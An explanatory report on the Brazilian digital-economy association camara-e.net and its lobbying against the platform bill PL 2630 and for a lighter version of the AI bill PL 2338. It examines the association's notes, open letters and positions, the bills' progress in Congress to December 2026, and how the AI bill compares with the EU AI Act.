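# Camara-e.net's lobbying for a lighter Brazilian AI bill, PL 2338

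## What is camara-e.net, and how can it influence a bill in Brazil?

The Câmara Brasileira da Economia Digital, or camara-e.net, is a Brazilian trade association for companies that do business online. It has pressed Congress to loosen Bill 2338 of 2023 (PL 2338), which would regulate artificial intelligence throughout the economy. In a June 2024 statement for the fact-checking outlet Aos Fatos, *Nota da Câmara Brasileira da Economia Digital* (2024), the association argued that the draft then before the Senate was harsher than the European Union's AI law. It said the draft would discourage foreign companies from offering their AI in Brazil and that businesses built on AI might disappear.

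The association accepted that the text had improved since the original bill. It asked for duties better suited to Brazilian conditions and more time to comment on each draft, but it did not ask the Senate to stop legislating on AI. Demands like these depend on how particular clauses are worded, so it matters a good deal who controls the wording at each stage and who has access to that person.

### The association and its members

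Camara-e.net was founded in 2001 as the Câmara Brasileira de Comércio Eletrônico (Brazilian Chamber of Electronic Commerce). *The coordination work of the Brazilian Chamber of Electronic Commerce* (2003), a newsletter item from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a body of about 150 leading companies that was coordinating the Brazilian private sector's proposals for a UN summit on the information society. The association still used its original name in August 2020 and had adopted its present one by September 2021. It kept the short form camara-e.net, which helps identify it in congressional files, where both full names appear.

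Camara-e.net described itself to legislators in *PL 2630/2020 (PL das Fake News)* (Teodoro, 2020), an email and technical note about PL 2630, a bill on the duties of social networks and messaging services. Arthur Teodoro of its legal staff sent the email and note, and Leonardo Palhares, then its president, signed the note. Palhares described the association's mission as promoting the sustainable development of the digital economy, and called it the main multi-sector body of its kind in Latin America. He said its members include providers of internet content and services, payment and digital certification firms, social media companies, banks and shops.

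These are categories, and Palhares named no company. Two years later, when the association wrote to the Senate about AI, *Contribuições ao Marco Regulatório da Inteligência Artificial* (Teodoro, 2022) put the membership at more than 100, again without names. "Social media" must include firms with a great deal at stake in both bills, but the term does not establish that Meta or Google, for example, was a member in a given year. A press report that lists the backers of several associations together does not establish this either. CriptoFácil's *Binance integra comitê de criptomoedas e blockchain no Brasil recém-lancado* connects one named company, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, with a committee linked to the association, but a seat on a committee may or may not come with full membership.

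Camara-e.net's members include banks, online shops and social networks, which want different things from an AI law. The association has settled its position on data protection by majority in a working group, and warned that the result may not be the view of any individual member. Its AI papers may well be similar compromises, so it would be rash to assume that they reflect only what its largest platforms want.

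Information on the association's leadership is incomplete. An undated biography from CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, lists Gerson Rolim as executive director at an earlier time. Palhares was president in 2020 and 2021. The most recent name is Igor Luna, coordinator of the association's legal committee, who is listed as a speaker at the *3º Seminário de Mercados Digitais e Governança de Dados* (2026), held by IBRAC, an institute for competition and consumer law. A member of the federal competition authority's council was on the same programme. Such events are one of the usual places where the association's lawyers meet regulators.

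### Its tie to the Conselho Digital

Camara-e.net is also connected to a second lobby group, the Instituto Cidadania Digital (now Conselho Digital, or Digital Council), which has a much larger recorded presence in Congress. Agência Pública's *How Big Tech Killed Brazil’s “Fake News Bill”* (2025), an investigation of the campaign against PL 2630, reports that the institute started in 2019 as a nonprofit with support from technology associations, including camara-e.net and the Latin American Internet Association. The institute served as secretariat to the Digital Front, a cross-party group of legislators. A parliamentary front has no vote of its own on a bill, but it gives a lobby a standing group of legislators already interested in the subject, and whoever runs the secretariat is in regular contact with them.

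Rebeca Mota, who coordinated the institute's work on congressional committees, entered the Chamber of Deputies 255 times from September 2021 onwards, more than any other technology lobbyist Agência Pública identified. Her total for Congress as a whole could be higher, because the Senate refused to release its entry records. The Conselho Digital replied that every organisation has the right to take part in lawmaking, and that it is up to legislators to weigh what they hear.

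The institute's link to camara-e.net is some evidence of the association's own lobbying, but not strong evidence. Camara-e.net helped set up the institute, and the two worked on the same side. But Mota represented the institute, and "support" could mean anything from a founding grant to a name on a letterhead. Her visits are evidence that the industry had regular access to the Chamber, but they do not show what camara-e.net asked for.

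Luísa Canziani, who once led the Digital Front, now chairs the Chamber committee examining PL 2338, according to Aos Fatos' *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules*. She told the outlet that her office meets with everyone who asks, and that no meeting had interfered with her views or the committee's work.

### The route of a bill and the openings along it

A Brazilian bill has to pass both houses of Congress. PL 2338 started in the Senate because a senator, Rodrigo Pacheco, filed it. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's passage, shows that the Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies for review under Article 65 of the Constitution. If the Chamber approves the text unchanged, it goes to the president to sign or veto. If the Chamber changes it, the bill returns to the Senate, which can accept or reject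 the changes but cannot add new ones.

The key figure in each house is the rapporteur, the legislator who writes the report on a bill. The rapporteur recommends which amendments to accept or reject, and can propose a substitute text (*substitutivo*), a full redraft that replaces the earlier version. The committee then votes on the rapporteur's text. A lobby that wants a clause changed can therefore try to persuade the rapporteur directly, or find a legislator to file an amendment and hope the rapporteur adopts it.

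The Senate's handling of PL 2338 shows how much influence a rapporteur has. Pacheco's bill went to a temporary committee on artificial intelligence, the CTIA, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. Senators had filed 198 amendments by the time the committee voted. Gomes adopted 27 in full and nearly 60 in part, and rejected the rest. For the floor debate, senators filed another 45 and withdrew 14, and Gomes recommended rejecting the remaining 31. The Senate passed his substitute with one adjustment of wording, so in practice a proposal made after the committee had finished came too late.

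Gomes also kept revising his text. The Senado Federal record has new versions from him on 4 July, 28 November, 3 December and 5 December 2024, and the list of accepted amendments was still changing between the last two. Such frequent revision favours organisations with staff who can read a new draft overnight. It also partly supports the association's complaint about short deadlines, though small civil society groups had more reason to complain. In Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the transcript of the committee's meeting on 28 November, one speaker acknowledged that points remained open and said that the later stages in committee, on the floor, in the Chamber and at the final vote were meant for addressing them.

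An association has several ways in, and they leave very different traces.

A technical note is the easiest to follow. The one Teodoro emailed in August 2020 has three columns: the bill's current wording, the wording the association wants, and the reason for the change. A legislator who agrees can copy the middle column into an amendment. The email ended up in a public file because it reached the office of the Senate's president, whose staff forwarded it within minutes. The association can also send notes before a bill exists. In June 2022, Teodoro wrote to a commission of jurists that was preparing an AI text for the Senate, arguing among other things against a central AI authority.

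Open letters and public statements put pressure on legislators from outside. Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025) recounts that companies and allied organisations issued several within ten days in May 2023, during the fight over PL 2630. Readers can see who signed such a letter, but not who drafted it.

Hearings are public too, but legislators choose the guests. One request to the Chamber's AI committee, listed by the Câmara dos Deputados (2025), proposed speakers from the national industry confederation, the Conselho Digital, the software companies' association ABES, and IBRAC, as well as a law professor. In the Senate, the CTIA held a hearing on self-regulation in September 2024 with speakers from the industry confederation and a Washington technology association, but none from camara-e.net. Legislators can hear business arguments in full without the association being present, which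 makes it harder to credit any one group with the result.

Office visits and draft amendments are the most private of these methods. On 6 April 2022, the day the Chamber was due to consider fast-tracking PL 2630, Mota wrote and submitted at least 12 suggested amendments, which various deputies then presented. Agência Pública could establish this only because her name was still in the files' metadata. Without it, the amendments would have looked like the deputies' own work.

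### Legal but unregulated lobbying

Lobbying is legal in Brazil, and no law regulates it. A bill to regulate it has been pending in Congress for nearly two decades, according to Aos Fatos. Lobbyists in the United States have to disclose their clients, the issues they work on and what they spend, but companies and associations in Brazil don't have to publish their lobbying budgets, register their meetings or declare what the meetings were about. Rafael Zanatta, a director of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, told the reporters on Agência Pública's project that the lack of a legal definition is part of the problem. He said that lobbying is not a crime, but that proper rules would forbid writing texts for a legislator's aide to present, which he said happens in Brazil.

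Journalists have filled part of the gap with building entry logs. Aos Fatos used Brazil's access to information law to count at least 83 visits to the Chamber by government-relations staff of Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI between 20 May and October 2025. Fifteen members of the AI committee received such visitors in their offices. But the logs record only a name, a date and a destination, and visitors can go anywhere once inside. The logs also don't show whether a meeting influenced a deputy. Deputy Vitor Lippi met OpenAI's head of Latin American policy on the day he called for lenient rules at a hearing, but he said the meeting came after the hearing and had no influence on him.

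The two best counts of technology lobbying in Brazil contain no figure for camara-e.net. The Aos Fatos count covers only company staff, so it excludes the association's own visits. A survey by the news outlet Núcleo, published by Agência Pública, found 75 government-relations professionals at 15 technology companies, but it expressly left out those who work for lobby organisations, including camara-e.net.

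The available evidence is mostly the bill texts and what the association chose to put in writing. Its spending on PL 2338, most of its meetings, and the part each member played in its positions are unknown. A lack of recorded meetings with a rapporteur does not mean that there were none, and a clause that matches one of the association's requests may have come from one of the other groups that wanted the same thing.

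### PL 2338 from 2022 to December 2026

The main dates in the life of the bill are these:

- **2022:** The president of the Senate appointed the commission of jurists to prepare a text on AI. The Chamber had already passed an earlier and separate AI bill, PL 21/2020, in 2021.
- **2023:** Pacheco filed PL 2338. The Senate created the CTIA on 15 August to examine the jurists' work and the various AI bills together, as its rapporteur Gomes set out in his report.
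- **5 December 2024:** The CTIA approved Gomes's substitute text.
- **10 December 2024:** The full Senate passed it and shelved PL 21/2020. An opinion article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) calls the vote unanimous, but the Senate's record names four senators who voted against.
- **17 March 2025:** The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber.
- **20 May 2025:** The Chamber set up a special committee, with Canziani in the chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. It held 12 public hearings up to 30 September, by the count of Data Privacy Brasil (2025).
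- **November and December 2025:** The committee missed its own timetable. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) had set 25 November as the deadline for Ribeiro's report and planned a vote before the end of the year. The report did not appear.
- **9 June 2026:** The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off a vote and made progress depend on talks with the Senate, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Ribeiro was still writing, as Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reported.
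- **16 July 2026:** Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the year's elections.

That postponement is the last confirmed step. According to public reports, as of early December 2026 the Senate has passed PL 2338 and the Chamber has not yet voted on it. It is unconfirmed whether Ribeiro has finished his report. Motta had a practical reason to consult the Senate first, because the Senate will make the final decision on any changes by the Chamber. The federal government's companion bill, also before the Chamber, would create the SIA, the national system for regulating and governing AI.

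A separate bill on digital markets has moved faster than PL 2338. Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara aprova projeto dos mercados digitais para regular big techs* (2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the Chamber had approved it. The bill imposes economic rules on large technology companies in advance, much as the European Union does. The vote did not change PL 2338, and Ribeiro's text is still the one for the association and others interested in the AI bill to influence.

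## What did camara-e.net do against the platform bill, PL 2630?

PL 2630 was meant to make social networks and messaging services act against disinformation and explain how they moderate content. Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced the bill on 15 May 2020, and the Senate passed a substitute text on 30 June. It would have covered services with at least two million registered users in Brazil. They would have had to label advertising and paid posts, check advertisers' identities, tell users why they had removed a post, publish a transparency report every quarter and appoint legal representatives in Brazil. Messaging services would also have had to limit forwarding and keep records of messages that spread widely. A judge could have fined a company up to 10% of its group's annual revenue in Brazil.

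The Chamber then made the bill much broader. According to Agência Pública, the provisions that the companies found unacceptable included liability for what users post, joint responsibility for misleading advertising and payment for journalistic content. Camara-e.net fought a changing text for three years, so some of its objections in 2023 concern clauses that did not exist when it first wrote to Congress.

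### The technical note of August 2020

Six weeks after the Senate vote, the association wrote the Chamber a technical note. The association called the bill well intentioned, complained that the Senate had rushed it, and asked legislators to rethink it. Teodoro also sent them replacement wording for most of the clauses that worried the association.

One of camara-e.net's proposals was to exclude applications whose main focus is e-commerce, because they exist to sell products and had nothing to do with the bill's purpose. The Senate text defined a social network as an application that connects users through linked accounts and centres on communication and shared content. That definition could arguably cover a marketplace where sellers have profiles and customers post reviews. The proposal was modest, and predictable from a body that still called itself a chamber of electronic commerce.

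Article 9 required messaging services to limit how often users could forward the same message and how many people could join a group. The association wanted to delete this clause. It argued that families, small businesses and charities use such groups to organise, that a cap on membership would violate the constitutional right of association, and that a law should not set the operating details of a product. It also proposed weaker versions of two neighbouring rules. The Senate wanted services to obtain a user's consent before anyone added that user to a group, and to switch off such additions by default. The association proposed instead a tool for controlling membership and another for blocking strangers, so a user's own contacts could presumably still add them without asking.

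The most substantial rewrite was of Article 10, on mass forwarding. Under the Senate text, a messaging service had to keep records for three months whenever more than five users sent the same message to groups or lists within 15 days. The records would show who had forwarded the message, when, and how many people had received it, but not its content. Services had to destroy the records of messages that reached fewer than 1,000 users. Because services cannot know in advance which messages will pass those thresholds, they would in practice have had to log forwarding by many people who were not suspected of anything.

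The association proposed that a judge first name particular users in a criminal case, and that only then would the service preserve and hand over data on the messages they sent and received. Each order would last 15 days, with up to three renewals, under the conditions that Brazilian law sets for wiretaps. General requests would be prohibited. This would have protected privacy much better than the Senate text, and it would also have spared the companies from keeping a large, expensive archive. But it would have made investigations harder, because a judge who acted after a rumour had spread might find no record of who had spread it.

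Other requests in the note are harder to defend on grounds of privacy. The Senate text listed ten items for the transparency reports, and the association wanted to delete nine of them, leaving only changes to a platform's policies and terms of use. It said that publishing detection methods would help wrongdoers avoid them. That is a fair concern, but it doesn't apply to the number of posts a platform removes. The association also asked Congress to cut the maximum fine from 10% of revenue to 2%, capped at R$50 million per infraction, and to give companies 12 months to comply instead of 90 days.

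The association also wanted to remove the exemption for services with fewer than two million users, arguing that a threshold discourages firms from growing, even though it argued elsewhere in the same note that the cost of a Brazilian office would keep foreign startups out. The largest platforms had nothing to lose from extending the law to their small competitors, but the note does not identify which members wanted the change.

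### The manifesto of nine associations

A working group in the Chamber rewrote the bill between July and December 2021. Camara-e.net was one of nine signatories to a joint *Manifesto* that called a Chamber redraft a digital step backwards. The association's website lists it under 2022. The other signatories included the Latin American Internet Association (ALAI), the IT federation Assespro, the advertisers' association ABA, the online advertising body IAB Brasil and the São Paulo commerce federation FecomercioSP.

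Much of the text concerned advertising. The signatories argued that new paragraphs in Article 7 would make targeted advertising unworkable and illegal, even though it complied with Brazil's data protection law and its 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil. They said advertisers spent R$23 billion on digital advertising in 2020, 90% of it on targeted ads. They also opposed collecting the identity of every advertiser, which they said would burden small businesses. In 2020, camara-e.net had suggested limiting identity checks to political and electoral advertising and making even those checks optional for the platform.

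On payment for news, the signatories said that a general duty to pay authors could force platforms to fund dubious content, and that the bill rewarded publishing news regardless of its quality. They added that platforms already sent readers to news sites for free. Publishers do benefit from this traffic, but the signatories left out the publishers' argument that platforms also earn money from having news on their services.

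The redraft required platforms to disclose how their automated moderation worked, how accurate it was, and how they monitored and controlled bias in it. The signatories said this violated commercial and industrial secrecy and would discourage innovation. They did not propose a narrower form of disclosure, such as confidential access for a regulator or researchers.

The *Manifesto* gives indirect evidence of how the requests of 2020 had fared. Its signatories complained that the bill's scope had grown to include search engines and platforms that connect businesses with consumers. Online shops may still not have counted as social networks, and the bill could still have exempted e-commerce. The signatories did not mention limits on forwarding or group size, perhaps because the limits had changed or because they had bigger worries. They still objected to message tracing and to the rules on preserving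 data for criminal investigations, so whatever the Chamber had done with Article 10 had not satisfied the association. Their complaint does not show whether judges' orders had replaced the Senate's blanket storage.

Some of the same demands appeared in the amendments that Rebeca Mota of the Instituto Cidadania Digital wrote for deputies in April 2022. According to Agência Pública, she proposed a longer wait before the law took effect, no joint liability for advertising providers, and weaker transparency duties to protect trade secrets. The longer wait matches the association's note, and the trade-secret argument matches the manifesto. This is good evidence that the industry shared a position, but not that camara-e.net drafted the amendments.

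### The open letter of April 2023

The bill returned to the agenda after the attack on Congress and the Supreme Court on 8 January 2023 and a series of school attacks. When the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, announced a vote for the week of 25 April, camara-e.net, ALAI and Assespro published an open letter, which the news site Congresso em Foco printed in full. They asked deputies to reject the urgency motion, which would send the bill straight to the floor, and to set up a special committee instead.

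The associations said they welcomed regulation and accepted that transparency and fair procedures for moderation were proper subjects for a law. They then made five objections:

- A duty of care and rules on systemic risk would push platforms to judge the legality of posts, which is a court's job, and to censor in private.
- A supervisory body created by the executive would let a government influence what people could say online.
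- Payment for news without a clear definition of journalism would reward disreputable outlets, and a ban on removing journalistic content would keep their material online.
- Joint liability for advertising would let competitors use complaints to get each other's ads taken down.
- A duty to report suspected crimes would turn platforms into a surveillance service.

They also described the bill's progress as tortuous and closed. They were right that the text was still unofficial a few days before deputies were due to vote on it. But Câmara dos Deputados' *Relatório adotado do Grupo de Trabalho* records a 2020 series of public debates with 11 panels and 72 experts, which was broadcast openly on YouTube and took questions from the public. The industry's concerns were part of the discussion from early on. Silva (2023), the report by Orlando Silva, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, notes a consensus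 in one panel that Brazil needed a law against disinformation, but without surveillance or barriers to innovation.

Other groups made similar requests. In a separate letter that month, the software companies' association, ABES (2023), called for a wider debate and for rules in line with those of other countries. The Chamber still approved the urgency motion on 25 April and did not create the special committee.

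### Who wrote the document about Bible verses?

That April, evangelical legislators received a document warning that PL 2630 could lead platforms to ban Bible verses. The warning was misleading, and it helped turn a powerful bloc against the bill. The sources disagree about who wrote the document.

SOMO's *Brazil*, a Dutch research organisation's account of technology lobbying, describes the document as anonymous and says that, according to later news reports, camara-e.net claimed authorship. It does not quote the association's statement. An opinion article from the time, Brasil de Fato's *O PL das Fake News não penaliza os valores cristãos* (2023), offers some support, saying that the platforms had used material of this kind to lobby legislators and that the association had acknowledged it. That is a weaker admission than authorship. Four days later, in *O Google não é padaria*, Dias (2023)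 attributed the story about Bible censorship to the association that founded the Instituto Cidadania Digital, without naming it. The description fits camara-e.net, but it could also fit ALAI, which supported the institute too.

Agência Pública gave a different account in September 2025, reporting that Meta produced a document that Deputy Sóstenes Cavalcante received at a meeting with Meta's lobbyists and Felipe França, the institute's founder. They delivered it on paper, as they usually did, to avoid leaving a digital trail. According to the document, a duty to prevent potentially illegal content could make platforms remove Bible passages that people often classify as prejudice or gender-based violence. It cited Leviticus 20:13, on sex between men, and 1 Timothy 2:12, on the silence of women. Three people inside Meta confirmed to the reporters that the company had led the effort to win over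 the evangelical caucus, but the report does not specify whether they also confirmed who wrote the document.

Both accounts could be true. SOMO mentions that the Digital Front circulated similar documents, so there was probably more than one version. Deputy Deltan Dallagnol posted his own list of threatened verses on 24 April, and the list CPAD News reproduced includes both passages above. He also made the same argument about potentially illegal content. These similarities suggest a common source, although anyone looking for controversial verses might well pick these two.

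Meta could have drafted a text that camara-e.net later took responsibility for, or each could have written its own. The first possibility would fit Agência Pública's description of trade associations distributing material that their corporate funders had already approved. But the outlet does not link this document to camara-e.net, and without the association's original statement it is impossible to tell which happened. At most, the evidence shows that people at the time believed the association had admitted some part in the document.

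Dallagnol told his followers that the bill would ban Bible verses, in a post that had more than 513,000 views on Twitter by 28 April. Comprova, a fact-checking project shared by Brazilian newsrooms, judged his posts misleading, as reported in Crusoé's *Projeto de lei não proíbe versículos bíblicos nas redes sociais*. None of the versions it checked banned Bible verses, and the text that the Senate sent to the Chamber already protected religious expression. Dallagnol replied that platforms might treat the verses as discriminatory and restrict them. Excessive removal is a reasonable worry when fines are high, but it is a prediction about how companies would behave, not a ban in the bill.

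### The changes to the text and the failed vote

Silva presented a new text on 27 April that protected the full display of a religion's dogmas and sacred books. Congresso em Foco's *PL das Fake News* attributes the changes on religious content to pressure from the evangelical caucus and to false claims that the bill restricted religious freedom. Crusoé reports that Silva also removed the word "discrimination" from a passage on public campaigns against hate speech, again to meet the caucus's demands.

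He also dropped the proposed supervisory body. Camara-e.net and its two allies had objected to that body in their open letter a few days earlier, so this is the clearest match between their requests and the changes to the bill. But according to Congresso em Foco, the evangelical caucus had been among the most active in seeking the body's removal, because caucus members feared it would police quotations from the Bible. If Camara-e.net did help spread the story about banned verses, it may have contributed to the removal both openly, through the letter, and indirectly, through the caucus. If it did not, the caucus's opposition is the better explanation for the removal.

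The concessions did not satisfy the caucus. Congresso em Foco's *Bancada evangélica critica participação do CGI no PL das Fake News* reported that on 2 May it was objecting to the role of CGI.br, the internet steering committee, in setting guidelines for oversight of the platforms. Silva asked Lira to take the bill off the agenda that day, officially to work in more suggestions, but in fact because he did not have the votes. A website that urged the public to put pressure on deputies had counted 236 in favour and 193 against on 26 April, and 223 in favour and 228 against three days later. The site's count was also part of the campaign, since the pressure was so strong that some deputies had asked the site to change their listed position.

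Google's campaign in those days was far more visible than anything camara-e.net did. Agência Pública found that Google spent more than US$350,000 on advertising against the bill between 27 April and 2 May, including a full page in the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo. YouTube, part of the same group, urged its creators to speak out. On 1 May Google placed warnings about the bill on its search page, but removed them after the federal consumer protection office threatened a fine of about US$175,000 an hour. Meta worked more through politicians. Its staff courted the evangelical caucus and met the mayor of São Paulo, who was to warn his party's members of Congress about the bill.

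Google told the outlet that it regularly discusses policies with legislators, as many companies do, and reports its contacts with the authorities transparently and in line with local rules. The companies denied having altered their systems to promote content against the bill, and Google said a university study of its search results had an inconsistent methodology. According to SOMO, the companies also defended the campaign as freedom of expression. The competition authority opened an investigation into Google and Meta, and the Federal Police opened a separate procedure against Google and others. The authorities shelved both the following year.

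Company lobbyists competed for credit for killing the bill, while a deputy quoted in Congresso em Foco's *Pressão de evangélicos sobre PL das Fake News foi recado para Lira* credited conservative legislators who would not accept censorship. Falavigno and Kuhn (2024), who studied the bill's passage through Congress, attribute its delays and restrictive changes to strong lobbying by the large technology companies. These explanations overlap, since the companies supplied arguments to legislators who had their own reasons to use them. Camara-e.net's documented contribution was to argue for delay and raise objections that many others were also raising.

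According to Latinoamérica21's *Regulation of Digital Platforms in Brazil*, Lira shelved PL 2630 in June 2024 and set up a working group to start again, saying the censorship narrative had "contaminated" the bill. SOMO puts the bill's end at the close of 2024. The full Chamber never voted on the text itself.

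## What did camara-e.net ask for on artificial intelligence?

Camara-e.net has held much the same position on AI since 2021. It wants a short law of general principles that leaves detailed rules to the agencies already regulating banking, health and other sectors, and it opposes a new AI authority. PL 21/2020 came close to this, so the association urged Congress to pass it. PL 2338 goes much further, and the association has asked the Senate to delay it, narrow it and drop its copyright rules.

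### Support for a law of principles

Igor Luna of the association's legal committee set out this position on 16 July 2021, at a Senate debate on another AI bill, PL 872/2021. In the transcript, Senado Federal's *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2021), he compared regulating AI at that point to regulating the internet in the 1970s, and noted that Brazil waited until 2014 to pass the Marco Civil. He supported a law with general guidelines that Congress could revise later, and thought specialised agencies should write more detailed rules. He said no body was better placed than the civil aviation agency, ANAC, to regulate AI in aviation.

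Luna also argued that developers can reduce bias but can't remove it at the outset. He gave the example of early speech recognition, which worked for American adults but not for teenagers' slang or British accents. It improved over time, and he said people would have missed its benefits if governments had required approval before release. This argument is reasonable for voice assistants but weaker for a system that screens job applicants, because wrongful rejections harm applicants while the system improves.

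He ended by asking senators not to rush. Two months later, the association signed ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* (2021), which urged the Chamber to pass PL 21/2020, then moving under an urgent procedure. Its 15 signatories backed a substitute text that Luísa Canziani, the bill's rapporteur at the time, had presented on 28 September, and they thought the country was ready for it. The two cases differed, since senators had proposed 17 amendments that would have greatly widened PL 872/2021. Even so, how quickly the association wanted Congress to act seems to have depended on whether it liked the text.

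The signatories approved of Canziani's text because it encouraged good practice without banning any use of AI in advance. They saw no need for a new authority or specific penalties, because the Constitution and existing laws already applied to AI and public money was scarce. In *Parecer*, his opinion as rapporteur of PL 2338, Gomes (2024) wrote that PL 21/2020 reached the Senate with only ten articles, one of which left regulation to sector agencies. PL 2338 had 45 when Pacheco filed it.

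In June 2022, Teodoro sent the commission of jurists five requests on the association's behalf:

- Sector agencies should regulate AI, and a general AI law should only fill the gaps they leave.
- Companies should write codes of conduct within a framework set by the state.
- The law should give general criteria for risk, and agencies should decide in context which uses are risky. Even the riskier uses should stay legal if companies take proportionate precautions.
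- Existing liability law should remain, with heavier restrictions only where someone intends to harm society.
- AI systems should be transparent, but the law should be cautious about requiring "explainability", because experts had not settled what companies must explain and the duty could expose trade secrets.

The request on risk conflicts most with PL 2338, which lists banned and high-risk uses in the law itself. With a list, companies and the public know in advance where the strictest duties apply, though the list may become outdated. The request on liability is harder to defend. People could still sue for damages, but companies are more likely to cause harm through carelessness or poor data than on purpose, so if heavier restrictions depended on intent, most harm would not trigger them.

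### Reasons to wait

By November 2023 the CTIA was working on PL 2338, and camara-e.net joined a coalition that asked the CTIA to slow down. The Coalizão pela Inovação & Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial (2023) named the association at the head of its open letter, along with ABES, ALAI and the Instituto Cidadania Digital. The letter's best argument was that the jurists had little chance to take generative AI into account, because they delivered their draft in December 2022, a month after Brazilians first gained access to a generative AI platform.

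The coalition wanted the Senate to extend the CTIA's term and to wait for two more international technical standards and for the G7 countries to finish their work on AI principles. It also asked for a text consistent with the ongoing talks between the European Union and the United States. Each request is defensible, but together they would have made a Brazilian law depend on several foreign timetables.

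The coalition returned to Luna's aviation example, adding that ANAC had issued 4,098 rules and orders between 2006 and 2023. It asked senators to consider PL 21/2020 instead of starting from fixed risk categories. It also warned that PL 2338's penalties and liability rules would make Brazil's regulation one of the strictest in the world.

### The open letter of April 2024

The broadest of these appeals was *Diretrizes e alternativas para o debate sobre o Marco Regulatório*, an open letter to Congress with 36 signatories. They included camara-e.net, the Conselho Digital and associations of hospitals, health insurers, drug makers, private universities and credit bureaus. ABES's *More than 30 entities from different sectors sign an Open Letter* (2024) dates the letter's presentation to 10 April 2024, at an event in Brasília that ABES held with three other signatories. Gomes, the rapporteur,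 attended, as did Canziani.

The signatories wanted any new law to build on existing law, because AI has many purposes and its risks depend on how people use it. They wanted the agencies that already regulate each sector to fill any gaps with technical rules, which are easier to update than statutes. They opposed a central AI regulator with the power to make rules and impose penalties, arguing that it would add bureaucracy and weaken the protection of rights. They accepted that someone would have to coordinate the agencies and settle disputes between them, but thought an existing institution could do it.

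Finally, they asked for a regulatory impact analysis, a study of a rule's likely costs and benefits, before Congress voted on any "general and prescriptive" AI bill. That description fits PL 2338 but not PL 21/2020, which set out principles. The 2021 manifesto for PL 21/2020 did not include this request.

The case against a central regulator is strongest for banks and hospitals, which already answer to expert agencies, and much weaker for social networks or recruitment software, which have no sector regulator. Gomes took this into account when drafting the central authority's powers, giving it full power over activities that no specific agency covers, which include the work of some camara-e.net members.

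In an annex, the signatories listed laws that they thought already dealt with AI. One was the Consumer Protection Code, which gives customers a right to clear information. The signatories took this to include the reasons for a business decision, whether or not AI made it. Under the code, suppliers must compensate customers for damage from defective AI even if the suppliers were not at fault, and the burden of proof can shift to them. Someone refused a loan by an automated system could therefore ask the lender why, and sue if a defect caused harm. Financial regulators also have rules on the accuracy, documentation and auditing of such models.

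The consumer code does protect customers, but mostly after the harm, and only if they suspect that something went wrong. A person who gets a slightly lower score from a biased model may never find out. The signatories themselves noted that the data protection law limits the right to a review of automated decisions to specific cases.

IRIS's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022), a civil society submission to the jurists, objected that PL 21/2020 merely called for mitigating discriminatory uses and recommended that developers try to reduce biases contrary to existing law. It said this wording left dangerous gaps and went against the Constitution and the Inter-American convention against racism, which Brazil had recently ratified. The objection came nearly two years before the open letter but also applies to it, since the letter relied on existing law to deal with discrimination.

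### The statement of June 2024

The association responded on its own to Gomes's preliminary report on 25 June 2024. Its response, the *Nota da Câmara Brasileira da Economia Digital*, is better evidence of its position than letters it signed with dozens of other groups. The association criticised the draft for creating legal uncertainty and copying a European model, and expected it to harm investment and services.

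The association complained of legal uncertainty, saying the text was vague, left critical definitions to the executive and postponed decisions about who would regulate. The substitute text in Gomes's June opinion supports part of this complaint, though it may differ from the draft the association had read. It left the choice of central authority to the federal government and had two different sets of Articles 32 to 34. Article 74 referred to the practices banned by Articles 13 and 14, but Article 14 listed high-risk uses that would remain legal.

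Camara-e.net objected to delegation, even though it had been asking Congress since 2021 to leave the details to regulators. Its objection makes most sense for the choice of enforcement authority, since companies needed to know who would enforce the law.

The association also argued that Europe's economy was very different from Brazil's and that the European Union's AI Act was untested in practice. The second point was correct, as the Act did not enter into force until August 2024. The association's predictions about investment are harder to assess because it gave no figures. Gomes's text exempted research and testing before a product reached the market, and provided for supervised trials and lighter criteria for startups. Those measures would do little for a foreign company selling a finished model, so the fear that some services would stay out of Brazil had some basis.

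### Was the bill stricter than the EU's law?

The association made three stronger claims in the same statement: that the bill was harsher than the EU's law, that it would be the most restrictive in the world, and that it banned generative AI solutions. It cited no article for any of them. The comparison with Europe gives a mixed result:

| Subject | Gomes's text, June 2024 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
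| Maximum fines | R$50 million per infraction, or 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil (Article 46) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches (Article 99) |
| Platforms' recommendation of content | High-risk if large-scale, automated and meant to maximise engagement (Article 14) | Not on the list of high-risk uses (Annex III) |
| Initial risk assessment | Required for every system, unless an agency waives it (Article 12) | No general duty for every system |
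| General-purpose models | All developers must test for and reduce foreseeable risks, with independent experts (Article 32) | All developers have documentation or copyright duties; only those whose models pose systemic risk must assess and reduce it (Articles 53 and 55) |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk (Article 14) | Banned in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5) |

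The first claim was therefore partly right. Its best support, at least for social media companies, is Article 14, which classed the mass automated recommendation of content "with the aim of maximising usage time and engagement" as high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models would also have had more duties than in Europe, although the Brazilian authority could simplify them. But the fines were much lower. The 2% and R$50 million in Article 46 are the same figures the association proposed for PL 2630 in 2020.

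No article supports the claim that Brazil would have the world's most restrictive AI law. To support it, the association would have needed to compare the bill with other countries' laws, but it mentioned only Europe's. In November 2023, the coalition had placed PL 2338 among the strictest laws. Seven months later, the association called the bill the strictest of all, although it thought the text had improved.

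The closest thing to a ban on generative AI was a clause in Article 13 prohibiting systems that "enable the production, dissemination or facilitate the creation of material" depicting child sexual abuse or exploitation. The clause did not require intent, so a strict reading might have covered a general image generator that someone had misused. That would have been serious, because Article 46 required at least a fine for any banned system, and also a suspension of activities for companies.

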